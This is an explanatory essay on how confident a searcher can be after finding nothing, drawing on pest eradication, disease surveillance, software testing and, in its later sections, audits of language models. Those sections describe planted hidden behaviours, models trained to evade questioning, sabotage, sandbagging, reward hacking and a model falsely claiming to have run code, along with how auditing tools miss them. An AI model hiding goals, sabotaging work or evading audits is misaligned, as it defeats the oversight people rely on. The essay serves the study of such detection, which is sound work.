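Here c/λ is the average cost of finding a target that is certainly present. Suppose a day of searching costs £1,000 and λ is 0.1 per day, so c/λ is £10,000. If a find is worth £200,000, the search should end when the probability of presence falls to 5%. From a prior of 0.2, that takes 16 days. If a find is worth £2 million, the search should end at 0.5%, which takes 39 days. A different prior would change the length of the search but not the probability at which it should stop.

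Anyone who routinely stops at 5% is therefore acting as if finding the target were always worth 20 times the cost of finding it.

### Weeds and pests

In pest eradication, the value of finding a survivor is the damage this prevents. Many programmes don't calculate it. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023) report in *Invasive species eradication* that a popular rule is to declare success after two years without a detection for animals and three to five years for weeds.

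Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, object both to such rules and to arbitrary thresholds of 1% or 5%. They consider certainty unattainable because surveys miss plants and seeds survive in the soil. Instead, they look for the number of fruitless yearly surveys that minimises the total expected cost, counting both the surveys and the expected damage if the weed escapes after being declared eradicated too soon. They calculate the exact optimum with stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards through the possible futures, and offer a simple rule of thumb that comes close to it.

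In an invented example of this trade-off, surveyors have just found a patch of weeds and pulled it up. Each year, any remaining infestation has an 80% chance of surviving to the next survey, perhaps as seeds, and the survey has a 60% chance of finding it if it survives. A survey costs £10,000, and an escape would do £1 million of damage. If the weed is still present, the probability that it survives the year and the survey misses it is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The overall probability that the next survey finds it is 0.48 times the current probability of presence.

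| Surveys in a row without a find | Probability that the weed is still there | Expected saving from one more survey |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.3% | £49,600 |
| 4 | 3.5% | £16,700 |
| 5 | 1.1% | £5,400 |
| 6 | 0.4% | £1,700 |
| 7 | 0.1% | £600 |

The surveyors should stop after five surveys, because the sixth would save less than the £10,000 it costs. If an escape would do £10 million of damage, each survey would save ten times as much, and they should stop after seven. A fixed threshold of 5% would end the surveys after four years in both cases, and a threshold of 1% would end them after six.

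Regan and colleagues applied their method to a real programme against the weed *Helenium amarum* and found that its managers had stopped searching later than the costs required, given the plausible range of each input. The managers had been cautious, but nobody had calculated by how much when they made the decision.

Ramsey and colleagues see the main weakness of this approach as treating the chances of detection and survival as known. As with any search of uncertain quality, using best estimates makes the searcher overconfident. Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, kept the cost framework but estimated the probability of presence from the pattern of past sightings, because detectability and persistence are often hard to measure. But a gap in the sightings is weak evidence of absence if people were looking less, and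 Ramsey and colleagues note that sighting methods work poorly when effort varies over time or space.

The damage from a false declaration is even harder to estimate than detection. A manager can price a second eradication attempt but not the loss of a native species or of the agency's reputation. Many managers consider these losses so large that they concentrate on avoiding a false declaration, and they still use thresholds of 95% or 99% confidence in absence. Ramsey and colleagues describe a compromise in which managers keep a threshold but set it based on cost, with an added term for their aversion to risk.

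The newer methods model the search itself in the most detail. Analysts divide the island or district into grid cells smaller than an animal's home range. They assign each trap or camera a detection probability that falls with distance from the centre of an animal's range, and combine these probabilities with a map of where survivors would probably live. The inputs are probability distributions instead of single numbers. Analysts then calculate the surveillance sensitivity, S, which is the probability that the whole effort would detect the pest if it were present at a stated minimum level. S equals one minus the miss probability. For eradication, the stated minimum is usually one occupied cell, because eradication requires removing the last survivor.

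The prior confidence that a pest is gone depends on the eradication work done before the survey. Ramsey and colleagues imagine two identical islands, one fully covered with rat poison and the other with large gaps in the bait. If equal surveys find no rats on either island, the first is still more likely to be free of them. The success rate of past programmes is another guide. A database of island eradications lists more than 1,550 attempts, of which 1,081, or about 70%, succeeded. Raising confidence from 70% to 95% takes a survey with a sensitivity of 0.88 that finds nothing. Starting from 90%, the required sensitivity is 0.53 to reach 95% and 0.91 to reach 99%.

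Large programmes clear one zone at a time, and the chance that they have wrongly declared at least one zone free grows with each zone. If managers declare ten zones free at 95% confidence each, the probability that all ten are free is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Cheap monitoring, such as reports from the public, therefore has to continue in the cleared zones.

This monitoring becomes more likely to detect survivors over time, because they breed. Suppose it has a 10% chance per year of detecting a pest that occupies one cell. Over five years, it would miss a pest that stays in that cell 59% of the time. If the number of occupied cells doubles each year after the first, from 1 to 16, it would miss the pest only 4% of the time. Five years without a detection would then raise confidence that all ten zones are free of the pest from 60% to 98%, compared with 74% if the pest did not spread. The gain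 depends on survivors spreading as assumed, so it is smallest for a pest that persists in low numbers.

### Design prevalence and scenario trees

A vet who wants to show that a country is free of a disease cannot test every animal, and no test is perfect. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe the usual way round this. The vet chooses a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and asks how likely the survey would have been to find at least one case if the disease were present at that level. If a test detects a share Se of infected animals and the design prevalence is P, then testing n animals gives, by the same calculation as in the survey for the salamander fungus,

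S = 1 − (1 − P × Se)^n

Testing 300 foxes with a test that detects 80% of infections gives an S of 91% at a design prevalence of 1%, and 21% at a design prevalence of 0.1%.

Real surveillance mixes sources of very different quality, and the standard tool for combining them is the scenario tree. The tree follows one individual through everything that must happen before the authorities learn of an infection. Some branches divide the population into groups with different risks, one gives the chance of infection at the design prevalence, and the rest give the chances of detection at each step. Multiplying the probabilities along each path that ends in a detection, then adding the results, gives the chance that one individual reveals the infection. Vets assume the system raises no false alarms, because they follow up every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it.

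*An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) builds such a tree for polio in Australia, where doctors are supposed to report every child under 15 with sudden limp paralysis and send stool samples for testing. At a design prevalence of 1 in 100,000, about 200 Australians would be infected, roughly 40 of them children under 15. Polio paralyses at most about 1% of the people it infects, so the expected number of paralysed children among those 40 is less than 0.5. Some states reported only about half as many cases of paralysis as expected, and only 29% of the reported cases had adequate stool samples. The laboratory test is 97% sensitive. Combining these figures gives surveillance an 8.2% chance per month of detecting polio at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, and a 0.9% chance at 1 in a million.

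The tree also shows that monthly sensitivity would rise from 8.2% to 23.8% if every state met the World Health Organization's targets for reporting and sampling, while a perfect laboratory test would hardly change it.

### When the target can come back

Unlike a wreck, which stays where it is, a disease can arrive the day after a survey. This limits how confident repeated surveys can make us that the disease is absent.

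Let F be the probability of absence after a survey that found nothing. Before the next survey, the infection returns with probability i, so the probability of absence falls to F(1 − i). If that survey has sensitivity S and also finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

new F = F(1 − i) / [1 − S(1 − F(1 − i))]

The denominator is the probability of a null result, which is one minus the chance that the infection is there and the survey detects it. Confidence settles where the new F equals the old one. This requires the denominator to equal 1 − i, so that S(1 − F(1 − i)) = i. Solving for F gives

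F = (1 − i/S) / (1 − i)

At this level, the chance that the next survey finds the infection equals the chance that the infection arrived since the last survey. Each negative survey raises confidence by as much as the risk of new infection lowers it before the next survey.

Suppose infection has a 1% chance of returning before each survey (i = 0.01), and a survey has a 50% chance of detecting it if it is present (S = 0.5). As surveys keep finding nothing, confidence that infection is absent levels off at F = 0.98/0.99, or 99.0%. Someone who starts at 50% confidence reaches 95.9% after five surveys and 98.9% after ten. If the infection could not return, ten surveys would give 99.9%. With S = 0.1, confidence levels off at 90.9%. If S is no larger than i, confidence falls towards zero even though every survey finds nothing.

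Once confidence is near the ceiling, only better surveys or tighter borders can raise it. Watkins and colleagues derived this limit for polio in Australia, which had been officially free of the disease since 2000. They put i, the monthly probability of importation, at 0.0028, based on one imported case in 30 years. With a mean monthly sensitivity S of 0.084, the ceiling is 96.9%, and their full simulation reached it within five years. At a design prevalence of 1 in a million, confidence rose from 50% to only 56.5% after five years and 69% after twenty.

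### The fox tapeworm

*Echinococcus multilocularis* is a fox tapeworm that causes a human disease which kills more than 90% of untreated patients within ten years. Sweden, Finland and Norway required travellers to deworm their dogs before entry, and needed evidence that they were free of the parasite themselves. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, assembled the evidence from 2000 to 2009. Following a European proposal, they set the design prevalence, which is the share of animals assumed to be infected if the parasite is present, at 1% in foxes. They set it much lower in pigs, wild boar and voles. Starting from a 50% probability of freedom from the tapeworm, they calculated that the probability at the end of 2009 was 99% for Sweden and 98% for Finland and mainland Norway.

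The number of animals examined was a poor guide to how likely the search was to find the tapeworm. Swedish inspectors looked at more than 295,000 pigs and wild boar over the decade, but in any one year these inspections had no more than about a 3% chance of detecting the tapeworm if it was present. Few pigs would carry it, and few inspectors would recognise the marks it leaves on a liver. Most of the chance of detection came from examining roughly 300 foxes a year.

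Wahlström and colleagues then varied their assumptions. Lowering the prior probability of infection from 50% to 20% made no difference to the final figures. Lowering the design prevalence in foxes made a large one:

| Design prevalence in foxes | Sweden | Norway | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 54% | 35% | 98% |

Finland's figure held because experienced biologists had dissected nearly 20,000 voles and other small rodents there. But the calculation cut the design prevalence in foxes twentyfold and left it at 0.24% in rodents. Foxes catch the tapeworm by eating rodents, so if it were that much rarer in foxes, it would probably be rarer in rodents too. Finland's result is therefore less robust than it looks in the table.

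The paper appeared in February 2011. By early April, Swedish scientists had reported two infected foxes from the same place in south-west Sweden, the first shot in December 2010. After wider testing, Olsson, Hörnfeldt and colleagues (2011) put the national prevalence in foxes at about 0.1% to 0.2% in *Surveillance of Echinococcus multilocularis in rodents*. Finland and mainland Norway still had no known cases when Wahlström wrote about the subject again some years later.

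The tapeworm could have reached Sweden during 2010, after the period that the 99% covered, but it had more probably been there for longer, at a level the surveys were not designed to detect. Wahlström and colleagues had calculated from their assumptions that dogs had about a 14% chance per year of establishing the tapeworm in Sweden, or roughly three chances in four over a decade. They noted that this seemed inconsistent with a finding of freedom, and had suggested as one possible explanation that the parasite had already arrived but remained below the design prevalence.

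The formula for the ceiling shows how much the 99% depended on that choice. If i is 0.14 a year and 300 foxes are tested at 80% sensitivity, confidence settles at about 98% for a design prevalence of 1%. For a design prevalence of 0.15%, in the middle of the range Olsson and colleagues report, S is about 30% and confidence can't settle much above 60%.

### Software that has never failed

Software testers also search for faults that may not exist. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor acts only when conditions demand it, so engineers describe its reliability by the probability that it fails on a random demand. They simulate thousands of demands and hope to see no failures.

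A million tests will almost certainly miss a fault that causes one failure in a billion demands. Because a fault can always be too rare for the tests to reveal, testing alone cannot show that software has no faults. It can raise confidence that the software's probability of failure per demand is below a stated bound, b. For a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the target was 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

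Bayes' rule needs a prior for every possible failure probability, which few engineers could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, for example 70% confidence that the software has no faults at all. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. In Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the worst case for independent tests puts the other 30% just above the bound, where the software is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. After n tests without a failure, confidence in the bound is at least

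θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

where θ is the prior confidence that the software has no faults. This is the odds rule for an unsuccessful search, with a coverage of about bn. For a θ of 0.7, it gives the following numbers of failure-free tests:

| Bound on failure probability | 95% confidence | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,100 | 3,700 | 6,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21,000 | 37,000 | 61,000 |
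| 1 in 100,000 | 210,000 | 370,000 | 610,000 |

Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence roughly triples the number of tests, while a bound ten times stricter multiplies it by ten.

Conservative assumptions can require as much extra testing as a stricter bound. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free demands it takes to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, it takes 4,602. They then kept only the amounts of probability that the uniform prior gives to three ranges, and took the worst case that fits them. The number rose to 46,861. The first result therefore depended mostly on the exact shape of the prior, for which the engineer may have had no evidence.

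### What a prior belief in faultlessness adds

An assessor who starts out 70% confident that the software is perfect needs about 37,000 failure-free tests to become 99% confident that its failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor were initially 70% confident only that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, the number of tests needed would rise modestly, to about 42,000.

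The probability that software has no faults matters more for predictions about a long future. Software that fails once in a million demands will almost certainly fail in the next ten million, so only software with no faults can be trusted for an unlimited number. Salako and Muhammad show that, as the future considered gets longer, the worst-case probability of surviving it falls to the probability that the software is fault-free, which testing can do little to raise. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% probability to the software having no faults, 9% to a failure probability below 1 in a million, and 1% to anything worse. Testing can eliminate the 1%. In the worst case, the 9% belongs to faults so rare that no test would reveal them, so confidence that the software is fault-free never gets above 90/99, or 91%. The initial 90% has to come from evidence other than testing, such as a mathematical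 proof about the code or a very simple design.

A single failure removes this support, and it still has to be counted after engineers repair the fault. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure on record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the tests from zero. In their example, one failure raises the number of demands required from 46,861 to 52,320 in the worst case, and from 4,602 to 9,229 with the uniform prior.

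### Tests that succeed or fail together

All these figures hold only if each test is a separate chance to fail. If the test cases are all easy, or the program that checks the answers overlooks failures, thousands of successes provide little more evidence than one.

Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign a probability φ to positive correlation between tests. The worst case is software that only just breaks the bound and whose first result decides all the rest, so that it passes n tests as easily as one. As n grows, confidence in the bound levels off at

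θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

With a θ of 0.7 and a φ of 0.05, confidence can't exceed 93%, however many tests the assessor runs. To reach 99%, the assessor has to bring φ below about 0.007 by checking the test cases and the checking program. Correlation therefore limits confidence in the same way as a part of the search space that the search can't reach.

If an assessor has no prior belief in faultlessness, confidence can eventually fall as failure-free tests accumulate. Suppose the assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, with a φ of 0.05. In the worst case, confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 rises to about 90% after 35,000 failure-free tests, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 43% after 300,000. Software with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would probably have failed at least once in 300,000 tests, so a record with no failures fits better with tests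 that could not have revealed one.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, start from smooth priors for the failure probability and give positive and negative correlation a 5% chance each. Confidence again rises, peaks and then tends to zero, so this pattern doesn't depend on placing the probability at a few extreme points. They prove that it occurs whenever the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation. The possibility of negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, makes no visible difference when there are no failures.

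The fall occurs in the worst case, and an engineer with better evidence about the tests need not accept it. It is still a useful warning that a perfect record can become a reason to examine the tests.

Occasional failures can remove the problem. If software fails once and then succeeds many times, the first result clearly did not determine the rest, and confidence in the bound can climb towards 100% again. Like finding a dummy in a physical search, the failure shows that the method can detect something. But it is also evidence against the software, so the climb takes many more tests. Salako and Zhao's example is the self-driving car, which nobody expects to be perfect. The question is whether it causes fewer deaths per mile than a human driver.

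### Naming the smallest target

Every claim of absence in these fields includes a minimum size for the target, such as one occupied grid cell, infection in 1% of foxes or 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Changing this size usually affects the effort required far more than changing the confidence level does. With a perfect test, a vet must test 299 foxes for a 95% chance of detecting an infection in 1% of the population, and 459 for a 99% chance. If only 0.1% of the population is infected, a 95% chance requires 2,995 foxes. An investigator who is short of time can therefore reach an impressive level of confidence with the least effort by choosing a larger minimum size.

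Sometimes there is a good reason to choose a particular threshold. Watkins and colleagues note that polio infecting only 1 person in a million may be close to dying out by itself, so a search need not look for infection much rarer than that. A reactor's designers can decide what failure rate is tolerable, and faults that cause failures less often than that are acceptable even if they exist.

The tapeworm had no such natural limit. The 1% figure came from a proposal for harmonised monitoring, but the import rules were meant to keep the parasite out altogether, because experts consider it impossible to eradicate once established. Wahlström and colleagues say in their discussion that their result holds "at the set design prevalences". In their abstract, they state the high probability of freedom without this condition, though they add that the choice of design prevalences influenced the results.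 For Sweden, the survey supported a narrower claim, that the tapeworm was very probably present in fewer than 1% of the country's foxes, if any, and the 2011 discoveries do not contradict that.

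## How often do audits of language models find a behaviour that was planted?

A model audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviours or goals. Vets can learn how often a test misses an infection by trying it on foxes they know to be infected, but nobody has a full list of the hidden or unintended behaviours in today's models. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model on purpose, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditor identifies it. Each run is one complete attempt by an auditor, started afresh. The share of successful runs estimates q, the chance that one search finds a target that is present.

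Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Earlier studies had offered only a handful of such models. Some of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

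Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. The models then often described their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so a second round of training taught them to evade such questions. The milder form of this training only showed them evasive answers, while the stronger form also penalised revealing ones. In a post about the work, the researchers report that models trained on documents revealed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before the second round, and on about 2% after the stronger form.

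### Success rates with different tools

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model working as an agent, which means that it carried out the whole investigation by itself over many steps. It knew that there was a planted behaviour to find. It could always chat with the audited model, which included writing the model's standing instructions and holding long conversations. In most tests it also had one further tool:

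- **Prefilling:** the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.
- **User sampling:** the model writes the next message from the user instead of its own reply.
- **Text completion:** the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation.
- **Petri:** a separate auditing program holds probing conversations with the model, and the agent reads the results.
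- **Sparse autoencoders:** a second network breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.
- **Activation oracles:** a language model trained for the purpose describes the audited model's internal activity in words.
- **Steering:** the auditor alters the model's internal activity, for example in a direction associated with honesty.

Another interpretability tool, the logit lens, shows which words the model ranks as most likely partway through its computation. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion also had "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the replies.

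Each run ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The agent then made ten guesses, and a language model that had been given the answer counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. There were more than 11,000 runs in total, 16 for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Every run had the same length, so the results don't show how much more a longer one would find.

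| Tool added to chat | Average success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The unscaffolded tools did not help, partly because the agent often left them unused. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools made the audits worse. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and so missed behaviours they would otherwise have found. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agents pursued these false leads.

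The best tool, scaffolded text completion, did well mainly on the half of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with the milder training in evasion and 82.6% on those with the stronger training. Since the four kinds of model are equally common, its average on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. The hardest models were those trained on conversations and then given the stronger training in evasion. On these, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

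### The spread behind the averages

One of the models trained on documents expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only in conversations about specific legislation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with sparse autoencoders, because the tool showed features related to AI governance and the agent then asked about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

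Sixteen runs give only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 30% after one success, and 62% to 98% after 14. The gap between chat and the oracles is still far too large to be luck. But Sheshadri and colleagues used this model and 11 others while designing their tools, so the tools may suit it unusually well. The model that favours Anthropic researchers was not among those 12, so it gives cleaner evidence that the right tool can matter this much. Chat rarely exposed its behaviour, and none of the interpretability tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

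No tool was best for finding every behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it could read Petri's results, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. A success rate averaged over many behaviours is therefore a poor guide to the rate for any one of them, and an auditor facing a new model doesn't know which kind of behaviour the model has.

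Most audits can miss a behaviour even when it is almost certain to appear once someone raises the right subject. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave small models a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, which hardly ever surfaced in conversations about anything else. They ran 30 sessions on each model. Petri, adapted to look for preferences, identified the owl bias in 37% of sessions and the Fanta bias in 33%. The AuditBench agent identified them in 13% and 17%. In a further version, the model mentioned owls in 94% of its answers to questions about animal preferences, but Petri identified the bias in only 20% of sessions. In most of the failures, the auditor presumably never asked about animals, or asked but did not see the answer as a sign of bias.

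The auditor's briefing can also change the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on four pairs of auditor and audited model and varied what the auditor could read beforehand. The audited models had no planted behaviour. Judge models scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how badly the audited model had behaved. One of the behaviours scored was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. When the auditor could read records of the model's performance on a related benchmark, the average score for reward hacking rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. When the auditor had a real codebase instead, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another.

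These averages rest on about 20 conversations each. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase. The increase did not recur when Slater and colleagues framed the behaviour differently, and two other behaviours showed no consistent effect. Even so, an auditor who supplied the codebase would have judged one of these models nearly free of reward hacking, unlike an auditor who did not supply it. An audit's success rate may therefore not hold under a different set-up.

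### Pooling several runs

In 2025 Anthropic tested an investigating agent on a single model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Individual runs uncovered the goal 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

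Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on this work, records that the combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports, and that each run took three to eight hours. If every run has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87^10 = 0.75

The 42% that the pooled runs achieved is about what four independent runs would give.

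The right answer was probably often somewhere in the ten reports, but the combining agent didn't recognise it among the wrong ones. A shared unknown weakness, which often limits repeated searches, probably isn't the explanation, because all the runs were on one model and 13% is the rate for that model. If the pooled runs used the same settings, they should have succeeded or failed independently.

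AuditBench's success rates measure how often the planted behaviour was among ten guesses. The grader knew the behaviour and could pick it out, which nobody can do in a real audit. The rates therefore don't measure the harder task of working out which guess is right.

An auditor also can't simply count a model as caught whenever any session reports something. Talaei and colleagues reject this scoring method as unreliable when the auditor doesn't know the topic of the bias. If each session had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a clean model, 30 sessions would have a 79% chance of raising at least one.

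Another of Anthropic's agents ran hundreds of short investigations and found seven of ten planted behaviours. According to Boyer, it made two attempts from each of 255 starting instructions and kept the 60 most worrying conversations. Anthropic notes that a person then has to review its output. The test was easier than it sounds because the researchers had put the behaviours in the models' standing instructions instead of training them in, and the agent sometimes exploited those instructions to find them.

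### Audits with people

Anthropic's model with the hidden goal came from an earlier game for human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the goal, which is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. People also can't play again once they know the answer, which is one reason Anthropic turned to agents. In a later game, some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, and auditors who could only converse with the models couldn't tell which ones.

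Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign models. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to examine the results, and correctly classified all five as saboteurs or benign. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

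Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two clearly committed sabotage in their conversations with the agent, and it almost always flagged this in its notes on each one. But it left the evidence out of its overall summary, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. As with Anthropic's pooled runs, the agent had detected the target in individual conversations but missed it when combining the results.

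Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made this case easier. But the benign models behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases, so the saboteurs were harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say that the misalignment scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as released ones.

### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

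Some newer methods look for differences between the suspect model and another one, rather than relying on an auditor to hit on the right question. To expose the owl and Fanta biases, Talaei and colleagues trained a small add-on to the original, unbiased model to imitate the biased one. The add-on was too small to copy everything, so it mainly picked up the strongest consistent difference, which was the bias, and displayed it more openly. Petri's success rate rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta. On a second family of models, it rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. The method needs a copy of the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

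In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a hidden behaviour by training the suspect model on examples of it while letting only a small part of the model's parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour, even if it rarely shows it, should learn it faster than one that doesn't. They first made five pairs of models, identical except that one of each pair misbehaved when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its replies. Ten standard methods of eliciting hidden behaviour, with 100 replies each, failed to distinguish the two. Limited training distinguished them in all five pairs, usually most clearly when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change.

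The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. But Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly before this training. The auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, whereas the AuditBench agent starts with no idea what the behaviour is. In Anthropic's 2025 work, one agent was given a description of a behaviour and wrote an evaluation for it. Anthropic reports that the evaluation distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

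*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes a method that searches a new model for activity not explained by a dictionary of internal features shared by several models. Wu and Che planted odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in two models. In all six runs, the planted objective ranked first among the unexplained features.

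That is a good result for a small test, but an auditor would still have to interpret the feature. AuditBench agents often failed at this step. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was faking solutions to impossible programming problems so that they would pass the tests. The agent saw sparse autoencoder features about the format of competitive programming problems, but asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

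### False alarms on clean models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The agent must also finish with ten guesses, and would presumably produce ten for a clean model too, so it never returns a null result in the sense used so far. Treating its 64.5% failure rate with chat alone as a miss probability assumes that somebody would check the guesses and correctly dismiss the wrong ones.

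An agent that is scored as failing may still have reported a real fault. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, and reporting one of these instead of the planted quirk counts as a failure.

Treutlein and colleagues included two clean models, and the researcher flagged neither. But an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time. One of the clean models also gave a plainly false report when acting as a monitor, and the researcher put the chance that it was a saboteur above zero but below 50%. Kane and colleagues compared each suspect model with a clean one, but state that they have not established how often their method would flag a clean model or clear one with a planted behaviour. To measure those error rates, they would have to set a threshold in advance and apply it to many models of both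 kinds.

### Planted behaviours as stand-ins

Behaviours that researchers plant are probably easier to find than ones that arise by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an accidental behaviour may be spread more widely. Planted behaviours can also leave traces of their training material. For example, the model that favours Anthropic researchers wrote messages from imaginary Anthropic staff. Fuzzers, the bug-hunting programs described earlier, similarly did better on planted bugs, finding three quarters of them and none of the real ones.

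Some differences work in the other direction. The AuditBench models were trained to evade questions, whereas a model with an accidental fault may never have had such training. The auditor was also a small model, and a more capable one might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their four kinds of model is most like the ones that future auditors will face. This matters because the average across tools ranges from 51.3% for the easiest kind to 22.2% for the hardest.

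There is little direct evidence on behaviours that nobody planted. According to Boyer, Anthropic's investigating agent found that the company's production models would generate harmful content, but it missed subtler problems such as blackmail. Kane and colleagues tested two accidental behaviours in publicly available models. In one, Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search for prompts. Training on examples with only 5% of the adjustable parameters free to change produced 64% of the effect of unrestricted training. The same restricted training had no effect for two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

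Results like these are the closest thing to a test on real targets, but they too probably overstate how well the method works. Researchers can only test it this way on accidental behaviours that somebody has already discovered, which are likely to be easier to find than the rest.

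## How confident can a model auditor be after finding nothing?

Researchers have measured detection rates on planted behaviours, and these can be used to work through an entire audit, here with illustrative numbers. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has a certain kind of hidden behaviour, puts the prior probability that it is present at 0.2, and wants 99% confidence that it is absent. The auditor has to name the kind of behaviour because almost every model does something its developers did not intend, so a search for "anything wrong" would start with a prior close to 1. With a prior of 0.2, the probability M that the whole audit misses the behaviour when it is present has to be 0.04 or less.

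If each run finds a present behaviour with the same probability q, independently of the others, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. AuditBench, the benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues built, supplies several values for q:

| Detection rate per run | Where the rate comes from | Null runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 58.0% | Best tool, average over all models | 4 |
| 35.5% | Chat alone, average over all models | 8 |
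| 22.2% | Hardest kind of model, average over tools | 13 |
| 6.25% | Chat alone, one model sceptical of AI regulation (1 run in 16) | 50 |

An automated agent can do 50 runs unattended, but it is hard to know which row applies. Even the rate in the last row is uncertain. One success in 16 is compatible with a true rate of 30%, which would require 9 runs, or 0.2%, which would require more than 1,500. Starting with a uniform prior for the rate and averaging over the values that remain plausible after one success in 16 raises the number of runs needed from 50 to 66.

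### One average, two kinds of behaviour

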